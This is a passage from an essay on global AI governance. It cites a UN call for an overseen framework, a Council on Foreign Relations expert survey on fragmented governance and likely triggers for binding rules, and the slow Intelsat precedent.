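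On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Governments would still have to agree to the framework and decide what the overseers could inspect and what would happen to a country that refused.

In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that more than 80% of the foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations think AI governance will be fragmented in 2035. The experts were divided on whether a monopoly would be possible. About 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop the most advanced AI by then, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to have that ability. If the second group is right, any proposal that relies on controlling a few developers has to be put in place early.

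The experts thought a US-China agreement was the most likely route to binding rules, and more than 70% named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. Governments that wait for such an accident may have very little time to negotiate afterwards. Intelsat's members took nine years to replace their interim agreement with a permanent one, even though it covered only shared satellites.
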